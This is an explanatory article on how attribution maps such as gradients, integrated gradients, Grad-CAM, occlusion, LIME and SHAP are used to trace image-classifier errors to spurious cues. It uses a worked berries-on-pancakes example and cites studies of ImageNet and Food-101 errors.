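# Using attribution maps to find spurious cues behind image misclassifications

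## Image classifiers and what makes a cue spurious

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as dog breeds or dishes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labeled photographs without being told which parts of a picture matter. Training strengthens whatever helps predict the labels, and sometimes that is something incidental, such as the feeder next to a hummingbird. Researchers call this a spurious cue, and it can cause the classifier to mislabel a photograph of something else that contains the same cue.

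Attribution maps are one of the main tools for finding these cues. An attribution map scores each pixel or region of one image by how much it contributed to one chosen output of the classifier. People usually view the map as a heat map over the image, with the largest contributions in the brightest colours.

### From pixels to a predicted class

A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high is a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. Stanford's CS231n computer vision lectures (2025) start with the simplest way to turn such a list into scores for ten classes. For each class, the classifier multiplies every pixel number by a weight specific to that class, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the class score, or logit.

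Lecture slides by Batra use an example image with four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The cat weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the bias is 1.1, so the cat score is −96.8. The dog score is 437.9, the highest on the slide, so the classifier predicts dog. Suppose the picture shows a cat. The margin, which is the score of the wrongly predicted class minus the score of the true class, is then 534.7. In a classifier this simple, we can see how much each pixel contributes to the margin. The second pixel adds 300.3 to the dog score and subtracts 115.5 from the cat score, so it contributes 415.8 of the 534.7.

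Deep networks put many layers of computation between the pixels and the scores, and there the bookkeeping is much harder. The last step is still a weighted sum, though. The network first computes a set of feature values, 2,048 of them in the widely used ResNet-50, many of which respond to some visual pattern. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write the score of class k for an image x as

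f_k(x) = Σ_j w_kj φ_j(x) + b_k

where φ_j(x) is the value of feature j, w_kj is the weight that class k gives it, and b_k is the bias. A feature that responds to berries therefore raises the score of every class that gives it a positive weight, whether or not a berry looks anything like that class.

The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In *Softmax, Regularization, Gradient Descent*, Wehrwein describes the scores as unnormalised log probabilities, which means the ratio between two class probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores.

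In a constructed example with invented numbers, a classifier labels a photograph of pancakes topped with berries "waffles". (The documented food case is a confusion between fish and chips and french fries.) Waffles score 6.0, pancakes 5.0 and strawberry shortcake 3.0, and every other class scores too low to matter. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. The margin of 1.0 between waffles and pancakes makes waffles e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable. If the berries raised the waffle score by over 1.0 more than they raised the pancake score, they account for the mistake.

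To see how common the mistake is, engineers use a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class. Each cell counts the test images with that true class and that prediction. The diagonal cells count the correct predictions, and accuracy is their total divided by the number of test images. Pancakes classified as waffles and waffles classified as pancakes have separate cells, and the two counts can differ a lot.

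Confusions also carry over from one model to the next, at least in part. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used the confusion matrix of a classifier called EVA-02 to pick the wrong options in multiple-choice questions for other models. Accuracy fell by 10–15% compared with randomly chosen wrong options. So some pairs of classes are hard for quite different systems, though the confusion matrix doesn't show why.

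### Core features and spurious cues

Here, a cue is any visible property of an image that changes a class score. A core feature is a cue that is part of what the class label means, while a spurious cue occurs with the class in the training data but is not part of that meaning. These definitions are close to those in *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021). *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) gives an otter's fur as a simple example of a core feature. The grid of square pockets is a core feature of waffles. Berries are a spurious cue for waffles if they appear together in the training photographs so often that berries come to affect the waffle score.

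The definition of a spurious cue depends partly on a fact about the training set, which can be checked by counting, and partly on the meaning of a word, which can't. Neuhaus and colleagues concede that "a proper definition of spurious features is difficult", and Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, leave the final decision to people who know the subject matter. In practice, people often decide by vote. Singla and Feizi took 232 classes from ImageNet, the standard collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, and picked five network features for each. Five crowd workers judged every feature, and the majority called 160 of the 1,160 spurious.

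Whether berries are a spurious cue depends on the label. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Food-101* lists pancakes, waffles and strawberry shortcake among the 101 classes of Food-101, a public set of 101,000 food photographs. Strawberries are incidental to pancakes but part of what "strawberry shortcake" means, so the same red patch is a spurious cue for the first class and a core feature for the second.

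An algorithm can't be relied on to separate spurious cues from genuine ones either. In *Food-101* (2014), the paper that introduced the dataset, Bossard, Guillaumin and Van Gool searched automatically for image regions that distinguish each dish from the others. The search found the strawberries in strawberry shortcake and the fruit compote on cheesecake, though many cheesecakes have no compote. The method selected regions only by how well they helped to separate the classes, and both of these did.

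Singla and Feizi treat an attribute as core if it is part of the object and spurious if it is not. Their first user studies instead defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the right answer. Workers then marked limbs as spurious for the class "dog", since a dog is still recognisable with its limbs out of view. Under the revised wording, limbs are core, and so is the grid of a waffle, even where cream hides most of it.

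Singla and Feizi also give a formal definition. If L is the label, C the core features and S the spurious ones, then L and S are independent given C, meaning that once the core features are known, the spurious ones carry no further information about the label. They call this definition incomplete because it ignores other confounding factors. It also assumes that C is fully known. If berries and cream cover the whole plate and hide the surface of the batter, the berries are evidence about the dish, and a person guessing would use them too. A cue can therefore be informative and still be spurious, because its information comes from the habits of cooks and photographers and not from the meaning of the label.

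A classifier can be highly accurate and still rely on spurious cues. In Singla and Feizi's tests, a standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of their images of drakes (male ducks). Mild noise over any one of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while the same noise over core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

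Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious cue "harmful" only if it is enough to make a classifier predict a class when no object of that class is present. They distinguish two forms. In the first, a classifier labels a picture of a feeder with no bird "hummingbird". In the second, which they call a spurious shared feature, two classes both contain the cue but one contains it more often in training, and the classifier mislabels images of the other class as that one. Classifiers also labelled their photographs of bees sitting on a hummingbird feeder "hummingbird", which shows that the cue can override an object in plain view. The berry-topped pancakes would be an error of the second form.

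### Errors with other causes

A classifier can also be wrong, or look wrong, for reasons unrelated to a spurious cue. The picture may contain a second object that also belongs to one of the classes, the label may be mistaken, or the two classes may look alike. A tutorial notebook from OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running trained networks, has examples of most of these among photographs of dogs.

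A classifier labels one photograph of an Australian terrier "quilt", with a probability of 0.80, and a photograph of a beagle "car mirror". The quilt and the mirror are both in the photographs, and both are ImageNet classes, so the predictions are wrong only because each image is allowed one correct label. The attribution map of such an image can look just like the map of a spurious cue, because the bright region lies away from the labelled object. The two cases can be distinguished by checking whether the region shows an object that matches the predicted label. If the pancake plate is classified as "waffle", for example, a waffle at its edge would justify the prediction, while berries would be a spurious cue.

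The notebook's commentary adds that the same pattern might indicate a labelling error. Someone has to look at the photograph to check, because an attribution map doesn't show whether the label is right.

Some errors occur because an animal looks like a member of another class. The model classifies a sleeping Samoyed as an Arctic fox with a score of 0.95, and a dingo as a Chihuahua. It also classifies a Rhodesian ridgeback as a dalmatian, with a score of 0.98, because patterned shadows on its coat look like spots. This is a look-alike error under unusual light, since spots are a core feature of dalmatians. The shadows would be a spurious cue if dalmatians tended to appear with shadows in the training data, but there is no reason to think they do.

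These photographs are good illustrations but poor evidence, because the network received wrongly scaled images. The notebook's code subtracts the standard deviation from each pixel and divides by the mean, when it should subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. The results therefore don't support OpenVINO's conclusion that the model is "well-trained" and fails only in awkward pictures.

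Audits of ImageNet provide evidence of how common each kind is. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had a panel of experts review all 676 apparent mistakes of one strong classifier of the time. In 298 cases the prediction was right or arguable, or the label was at fault. Of the 378 real mistakes, 64.0% were confusions between similar classes and 13.8% involved spurious correlations. The latter amount to about 52 images, or one in thirteen of the apparent mistakes.

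Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) automated the sorting in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* and ran it on 962 models. Missing second labels explained up to 60% of a model's errors. Their procedure checks the most forgivable explanations first and stops at the first that fits, so the count for spurious correlations leaves out every error that also has a milder explanation. Pancakes and waffles are similar foods, for example, so a procedure of this kind could file the pancake photograph under look-alikes even if the berries caused the error. A low count is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model doesn't rely on spurious cues.

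ImageNet's validation labels are worse than earlier audits suggested. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation images. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images showed objects of several classes, and 3.8% showed no ImageNet class at all. The best classifier they tested, EVA-02, got 91.4% right on the corrected labels, so wrong labels do not explain all misclassifications.

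Food photographs have the same problem. *FoodX-251* (2019) describes web searches for a single dish that returned pictures of several dishes. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) reports that about 18.4% of the labels are wrong in Food-101N, a separate set of web photographs with the same classes as Food-101. In Food-101 itself, Bossard and colleagues cleaned the 250 test images of each class by hand and deliberately left the 750 training images uncleaned. A wrong label is therefore less likely to explain an error on a test photograph than on a training photograph.

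### From a bright region to a better classifier

Suppose a classifier predicts "waffles" for a correctly labeled image of a plate with berries but no waffle, and the attribution map for "waffles" is brightest over the berries. We need five premises to conclude from this that the berries caused the error and that the classifier should learn to ignore them.

1. The map shows what moved the score. The pixels under the bright region did raise the waffle score, and the brightness is not a by-product of the way the method computes the map.
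2. That movement decided between the two classes. The berries raised waffles over pancakes by enough to account for the margin.
3. The region is correctly named and recurs across errors. "Berries" is the right description, as opposed to the colour red or the cream underneath, and the same thing turns up in other misclassified pancake photographs.
4. Changing the cue alone changes the prediction. With the berries gone and everything else as it was, the classifier answers "pancakes".
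5. Training the cue away improves the classifier where it matters. After retraining it makes fewer mistakes on the photographs people will actually give it.

Each of these can fail while the ones before it hold. Berries might raise the scores for waffles and pancakes equally. An accurate map of the waffle score would then highlight the berries even though they didn't affect the prediction. Someone who already suspects the berries can edit them out and check the new prediction without computing a map, so the map is mainly useful for suggesting what to test.

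Retraining can help less than expected even when the berries did cause the error, because spurious cues also produce correct answers. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) reports 84 classes in which misclassified images had unusually high activation of spurious features and low activation of core ones, as one would expect if the spurious features caused the errors. In other classes, the core features failed and the spurious ones led to the correct answer. A classifier that no longer responds to berries may classify the pancakes correctly but start to misclassify some of the waffles.

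## How a shared ingredient pulls one class toward another

Berries can change a prediction if they are more common on waffles than on pancakes, even if some waffles lack them and some pancakes have them.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a classifier has two classes, waffles and pancakes, and is trained on 1,000 photographs of each, with berries in 600 of the waffle photographs and 100 of the pancake photographs. A training photograph with berries is therefore six times as likely to show waffles as pancakes.

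Log-odds make it easy to combine the evidence from berries with other evidence. The log-odds for waffles is the natural logarithm of the probability of waffles divided by the probability of pancakes, and it equals the waffle score minus the pancake score. If berries and shape are independent within each class, their contributions add. Berries add ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 to the log-odds for waffles. Their absence subtracts ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81, because 900 pancake photographs but only 400 waffle photographs have no berries. The weight on berries is the difference between these two contributions, 1.79 − (−0.81) = 2.60.

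Now take a photograph of pancakes whose shape adds 1.2 for pancakes. Positive numbers in the table favour waffles.

| The same pancakes | Shape | Berries | Log-odds | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without berries | −1.20 | −0.81 | −2.01 | pancakes, 88% |
| with berries | −1.20 | +1.79 | +0.59 | waffles, 64% |

The model would classify the photograph with berries as pancakes only if the shape evidence exceeded 1.79, which on its own would make pancakes six times as probable as waffles. Clear photographs exceed this threshold, so the berries change the classification only when the shape is ambiguous.

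The classifier is in one sense correct if plates in the world follow the training mix, because 64% of the photographs with berries and this much shape evidence are then waffles. It goes wrong when the mix changes. In a café that puts berries on 60% of its waffles and 60% of its pancakes, berries carry no information about the class, and the correct probability of pancakes for this photograph is 77%.

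Independence is a strong assumption. If berries and whipped cream always appear together and the classifier gives each its full 1.79, it counts the same evidence twice. Training can correct for this by lowering both weights, so the sum illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict a real network's weights.

Berries pull images mainly toward waffles, where they are common. Their presence adds 1.79 toward waffles, while their absence adds only 0.81 toward pancakes. That smaller push can still cause an error. A waffle without berries, whose grid adds only 0.5 toward waffles, would be classified as pancakes with 58% probability. This error is harder to find by looking because the photograph contains no berries.

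### Why training favours easy cues

So far the berries have helped because shape alone left some doubt about the class. Networks also pick up such cues when shape alone is enough to classify every training photograph correctly, because of how they learn.

Training repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers a loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. With two classes, the strength of the adjustment from one photograph is proportional to the probability given to the wrong class. The classifier initially gives a waffle photograph with berries a 50% probability of being waffles, so the strength is 0.50. If the network learns the berries first and they add 1.79 to the log-odds of waffles, that probability rises to 86% and the strength drops to 0.14. The photograph then contributes less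 than a third as much to learning the grid as it would have without the berries.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) names this effect and demonstrates it with a network of 500 hidden units trained to separate two groups of points in a plane. When only a curve could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them by a very small margin, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and the standard remedies for overfitting didn't change this.

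The preference can be extreme. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on artificial data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Each feature predicted the label perfectly, but the networks used only the simple one. Scrambling all the complex features left performance perfect, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was removed from the training data.

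A classifier can rely on an imperfect feature even when a perfect one is available, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each of their examples contained a number equal to the label, a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and 298 numbers of random noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right, but its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing, on new examples where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had relied on the shortcut for most of the training set and used the noise to memorise the hundred or so exceptions.

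Cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, so training tends to favor features that produce a large lead with small weights. A weight of 0.1 on a feature of size 10 adds as much to the lead as a weight of 1 on a feature of size 1. Puli and colleagues prove that training favors the shortcut if it is large enough. They chose its size to match the common observation that networks learn shortcuts first, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a red berry is easier to learn than a grid of pockets, though it probably is, at least where cream covers half the grid.

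*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a newer proof that is not restricted to linear classifiers. In its setup, the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, which neither input reveals alone, while a third input usually matches the label. A two-layer network learns the third input first, exponentially fast, and this suppresses learning of the true rule. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third input matches the label and 0% on examples where it does not.

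The proof requires the share of exceptions to the shortcut to shrink toward zero as the number of inputs grows. In the berry example, however, "berries mean waffles, no berries mean pancakes" fails for 10% of pancakes and 40% of waffles, or a quarter of all the photographs. For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut. This is much closer to the classifier in the table, which uses both shape and berries.

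### Sauce, dumplings and fries

Food photographs with different labels often share ingredients, because the label names one dish and the picture usually shows several things. Kaur, Sikka and Divakaran (2017), in *Combining Weakly and Webly Supervised Learning for Classifying Food Images*, trained a network on photographs from Google image search and Food-101. Each photograph had one label, regardless of how many foods it showed, and some labelled guacamole showed mostly nachos.

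The network computed each class score from an 8-by-8 grid of local scores. Enlarging this grid to the size of the photograph produced a heat map. For a photograph of fried rice, the map correctly highlighted the rice. For some photographs of gyoza (Japanese dumplings), it highlighted the sauce. Chicken and rice occurred together so often that the network learned them as one category.

Sauce would help to identify gyoza, just as berries help to identify waffles, if few other dishes come with it. In that case, another dish served with a similar sauce should be at risk of being misclassified as gyoza. Kaur and colleagues didn't test this. They show only a few training photographs and don't report how often the map failed to highlight the dumplings, so the sauce is a plausible cause but not yet an established one.

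They also found high confusion between french fries and fish and chips, which they attribute to the labels. They write that fish and chips "always contains" french fries, but training treated the two as unrelated classes. Some test photographs of french fries were misclassified because the network responded to another, partly hidden food. The correct label was often still among the five highest-scoring classes, as it was for 90.8% of the whole test set. In those cases the network had detected the fries but scored another class higher.

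Non-food objects can have the same effect. In *Vulnerabilities in Food Image Classification*, Siłkowski used attribution maps to look for recurring non-food features in the errors of a later network with 89% accuracy on Food-101. He pasted six suspected features onto other food photographs and compared each with a black shape of the same outline, to control for the food it covered. Only the plate had a significant effect. In one photograph, it changed the prediction from deviled eggs to macaroni and cheese.

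### When the ingredient belongs to the dish

Fries are part of both dishes, so this problem differs from that of berries on pancakes. If practically every photograph in both classes shows fries, their presence adds ln(1/1) = 0 to the log-odds, however bright they are on an attribution map, and the decision depends on what else is in the picture. When the fish is out of frame, nothing favours the right label. When a bowl of fries has something golden and battered at its edge, the classifier may answer "fish and chips".

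One of these two errors is more serious than the other. Peychev and colleagues dealt with a similar overlap in ImageNet, where the class "tusker" covers any animal with tusks. They accept "tusker" for a photograph labelled "African elephant", but not "African elephant" for one labelled "tusker", since the animal might be a boar. By the same rule, "french fries" is an acceptable answer for a plate of fish and chips, but "fish and chips" is a wrong answer for a bowl of fries, and only that error needs debugging.

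Strawberries on pancakes are a harder case, because strawberry shortcake requires them. Suppose 98% of shortcake photographs and 10% of pancake photographs show strawberries. Their presence then adds ln(0.98/0.1) = 2.28 in favor of shortcake, and their absence adds ln(0.9/0.02) = 3.81 in favor of pancakes. Absence is the stronger evidence here, as expected for a required ingredient, whereas presence was stronger for waffles and berries.

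Strawberries in a pancake photograph push the classifier toward shortcake more than berries push it toward waffles. A large weight on strawberries is still appropriate, because ignoring them would ruin the classifier's shortcake predictions. A list of "bad" ingredients for the whole classifier therefore wouldn't be much use. The classifier needs better evidence about the batter underneath.

In other dishes, the line between a spurious cue and a real one is even less clear. *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization* (2026) describes the classes of Food-101 as compositional, noting that apple pie may come with cream or look like another dessert, and that beet salad and tuna tartare can share a plating style and colours. Cream isn't part of the meaning of "apple pie", but many cooks would feel that something was missing without it.

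### Tracing an error to one feature

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) measured how often a single internal feature is enough to explain an error. They kept the features of a trained ResNet-50 and replaced its last layer with a sparse one, fitted with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The sparse layer can work with 20 to 30 features per class instead of all 2,048, and on a standard ResNet-50 it reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

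For their study of errors they used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because people find the features of such networks easier to recognise. It was much less accurate, at 57.65%, and used about 39 features per class. For each misclassified image x, with predicted class p and labelled class l, they gave every feature j the score

γ_j = (w_pj − w_lj) φ_j(x)

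Each feature's score is its contribution to the margin. The scores of all the features and the difference between the two biases add up exactly to the margin. Wong and colleagues then set the highest-scoring feature to zero and recomputed the prediction. It changed to the labelled class in 5,673 cases, or 26% of the errors. Their main text says "over 30%", but 26% fits better. If they tested on the usual 50,000 validation images, an accuracy of 57.65% means about 21,200 errors, and 5,673 is 27% of those.

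The berry-topped pancakes would count among these cases, but so would many errors unrelated to spurious cues. The berry feature contributes 2.60 to a log-odds margin of 0.59, so removing it brings the margin to −2.01. Setting a feature to zero reverses any decision whose margin is smaller than that feature's contribution, as long as no third class takes over. If a shadow looked like a waffle grid, removing the grid feature would also correct the prediction, even though the grid is a core feature of waffles. A sparse layer also concentrates the decision in fewer features, so the share could well be lower in an ordinary network.

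Wong and colleagues next tested whether people could see the pattern responsible for the error in the image. They sampled 1,330 of the 5,673 images and showed each to five crowd workers, without the true or predicted label. Workers also saw two feature visualisations beside the image, each a synthetic picture made to activate one feature as strongly as possible. One showed the feature that most favoured the true class, and the other showed either the feature behind the error or, as a control, a random feature.

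| Second feature shown | Workers said it matched the image | Workers said it matched better than the true-class feature |
|---|---|---|
| the feature behind the error | 70.7% | 60.1% |
| a random feature | 16.6% | 10.6% |

So in most of these errors, the network was responding to something people could also see. The workers weren't asked whether that feature belonged to the object, and the result is equally consistent with look-alikes and spurious cues.

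Pasting a pattern into new images comes closer to testing whether the pattern causes a prediction. In a separate study, Wong and colleagues had shown workers images from two classes that strongly activated the same feature, and asked them to describe any common pattern and say whether it belonged to the objects or their surroundings. Two of the patterns in the surroundings were a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". The researchers took photographs from other classes, marked a region by hand and blended in a fence or water from a web search. The predictions changed to "ballplayer" and "snorkel". The researchers say the edits worked consistently with the sparse layer and in some cases with the original layer, but they give no success rate.

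The fence and water examples are separate from the 5,673 errors. For those errors, the researchers switched off a feature inside the network but did not remove the pattern from the photograph. The two changes can have different effects, because berries may activate several features and a "berry" feature may also respond to tomatoes. Comparing otherwise identical photographs with and without the berries would show whether the berries themselves caused the error.

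The more features two classes shared in the sparse layer, the more often the network confused them. Pier and suspension bridge shared at least five features, and the network confused them at rates of 16% in one direction and 24% in the other. However, a network can share features between two classes simply because they look alike.

### How common these errors are now

Counts of spurious errors depend heavily on whether experts or an automated procedure make them. The automated procedure of Peychev and colleagues attributes up to 15% of the best ImageNet classifiers' errors on human-made objects to spurious correlations. It counts an error only if the predicted class often appears with the labelled one but is missing from the picture, as when a ski mask in front of the Alps is classified as "ski". It leaves out errors caused by a missing cue, like the waffle without berries. On the classifier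 that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed by hand, the procedure counted only 7 of the 52 errors that the experts had called spurious.

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, have since taken over much of this work. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started from 11,225 multiple-choice questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o flagged 1,717 of these as possibly due to a spurious cue, and human reviewers accepted 194. The study kept the 124 for which at least one model's accuracy was 30 points or more lower on generated images with the cue than on images without it. These are 1.1% of the errors, which is a minimum because the process excluded any case that GPT-4o failed to flag. A third of the 124 involve objects that usually occur together. For example, a model sees someone walking with ski poles and answers that the person is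 skiing.

OpenAI's o3 answered 29% of the 124 original questions correctly, compared with 85% of ordinary ones. The way the 124 were selected exaggerates this gap, because GPT-4o had failed all of them. o3 got 50% right on the generated images with the same cues.

Models also report absent objects because objects that usually appear with them are present. In *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), models were good at recognizing that a randomly chosen object was absent, but worse when the absent object often appears with what the picture shows. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched for images in which a model reports an absent object and found more than 950,000, in over 19,000 clusters of similar images. Because the search was designed to find failures, it doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary use, but it does show that they are systematic.

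In *World in a Frame*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) added a second dish, a foreign street or landmark, or both to pictures of a dish. They then asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to name the original dish and its country of origin. Accuracy on the name fell by 1 to 8 percentage points. On average, 15% of the answers about the country changed to the country of the added item, and backgrounds had a stronger effect than other foods.

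Outright errors are becoming rare. GPT-5.1 got only 3.4% of the questions wrong in *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), a test of culinary knowledge. In about half of its 115 errors, the model confused similar-looking dishes, and in about 28% it failed to recognise an ingredient. The analysis has no category for errors in which the model recognised an ingredient correctly but gave it too much weight, so some of the look-alike errors could be of that kind.

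Larger models don't reliably solve the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that classify an image by comparing it with short text descriptions. One test used composite pictures of city and country cars, each with a background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, that might or might not suit the car. Model size had almost no correlation with accuracy on the worst-performing combination of car, background and object (0.05, compared with 0.68 for ImageNet accuracy). Training data mattered more. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on their worst combinations, and models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1%. The two groups also differ in design, but comparisons between models of matched design showed the same pattern.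 ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to performance on this test. Two models that both scored about 83% on ImageNet scored 86.4% and 31.2% on their worst combinations.

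## What an attribution map computes

The first premise was that the pixels under a bright region raised the waffle score. Whether a map supports this premise depends on the method, because the common methods measure different things and can give quite different maps of the same photograph. The maps below all explain the waffle score, though another output can be better to explain when the prediction is wrong.

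In a linear classifier, a pixel's contribution to a score is its value times its weight. In a deep network, a pixel has no fixed weight because its effect depends on the other pixels, so each attribution method uses a substitute for the weight.

### Input gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest substitute is the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel changes slightly and all the others stay the same. If S_c(x) is the score of class c for image x, the map is

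M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x

One forward run of the network and one backward run give the gradient for every pixel at once.

Gradient maps tend to look like scattered specks. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that the specks are partly accidental. They moved in small steps from one image to another that looks identical to a person. The classifier gave the right answer all the way, but the gradient at a single pixel fluctuated sharply. Their remedy is to add random noise ε to n copies of the image and average the n maps:

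M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ_i M_c(x + ε_i)

Noise of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that averaging loses a little precision, since the average describes a neighbourhood of similar images and not just the photograph. Nobody knows what the correct map looks like, so Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye. They found that the averaged maps are cleaner, but this doesn't show that they are more accurate.

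Averaging over slightly noisy copies also does little to reveal a cue whose effect has levelled off, or saturated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034. A gradient map would show x as nearly irrelevant, although x accounts for the entire output.

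### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by adding up the gradients on the way to the photograph as well as at the photograph itself. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and fade it into the photograph in equal steps. They compute the gradient at each step, average the results for each pixel i, and multiply the average by the difference between the pixel's value in the photograph and in the baseline:

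IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The attributions then satisfy an equation called completeness:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = S_c(x) − S_c(x′)

So if the waffle score is 6.0 for the photograph and 0 for the baseline, the pixel attributions add up to 6.0. In the saturated example, x receives the full 0.993. Completeness is also a check on the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they advise using more steps if the error is larger.

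Completeness fixes the sum of the pixel attributions but not each pixel's share. Any other smooth route from the baseline to the photograph gives the same sum but may distribute it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues choose the straight line because it is the only single route that always gives equal credit to two pixels with equal values and interchangeable roles. That is a reasonable standard of fairness, but it doesn't come from the network.

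### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the network's internal features, so its maps are much coarser. A convolutional network, the type that ResNet-50 belongs to, computes a set of feature maps. Each feature map is a grid that records how strongly one visual pattern appears at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps A^k of the last convolutional layer and average the gradient of the class score over all Z positions in each:

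α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

This average is the weight of feature k. The attribution map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative totals set to zero by a function called ReLU:

L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

The result in VGG, a network widely used at the time, is a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Each cell covers a width of 16 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide, which is fine enough to pick out a pile of berries but not to separate a berry from the cream around it.

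For some networks, the map accounts exactly for the score. ResNet-50 averages each feature over all positions and then takes a weighted sum, so before Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, the map's cells add up to the class score minus its bias. In other networks, a feature may raise the score in one place and lower it in another, and Grad-CAM hides the difference by averaging the gradients over all positions. Sarpong and Commey describe HiResCAM, a later variant that avoids this by multiplying each feature value by its own gradient.

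Even an exact attribution applies to cells in the last layer, not to the patches of the photograph beneath them, because each cell combines information from a much larger area than its patch.

### Hiding parts of the photograph

Other methods use only the classifier's outputs. They hide part of the photograph and record how the score changes. In the simplest of them, occlusion, a patch p gets the attribution

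S_c(x) − S_c(x with p covered)

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face but not the ball made "tennis ball" the most probable class. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature responded to lettering, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, so a feature can be very active without having much influence on the prediction.

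Sundararajan and colleagues point out a weakness of such tests. The score may fall simply because the network was never trained on anything like the altered image, such as a plate of pancakes with a grey square on it.

LIME hides many regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a method for any classifier. For images, it first cuts the photograph into segments of similar pixels. It then makes many copies with randomly chosen segments hidden and runs the classifier on each. Finally it fits a linear formula that predicts the score from the list z of visible segments, by choosing b and the weights w_i that minimise

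Σ_z π(z) [S_c(x_z) − b − Σ_i w_i z_i]² + Ω(w)

Here z_i is 1 if segment i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, x_z is the partly hidden copy, π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω(w) penalises complicated formulas. The weight w_i is the attribution of segment i.

The choice of segments affects the result. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared several segmentation algorithms on malaria images and found that LIME's explanations differed between them. If the algorithm puts the berries and the cream in one segment, LIME cannot separate their effects, however many copies it uses.

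Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine revealing the segments one at a time and noting how much each one changes the score when it appears. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, describe the Shapley value as the average of that change over all possible orders. With d segments, and v(T) for the score when only the segments in T are visible, it is

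φ_i = Σ_T [|T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d!] · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

where the sum runs over every set T that leaves out segment i. An exact calculation takes 2^d runs of the classifier, which is 1,024 for ten segments and about 10^15 for fifty. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's fitting procedure gives Shapley values if π has one particular form and there is no penalty. That makes it possible to estimate them from a sample of copies. Their method is called SHAP.

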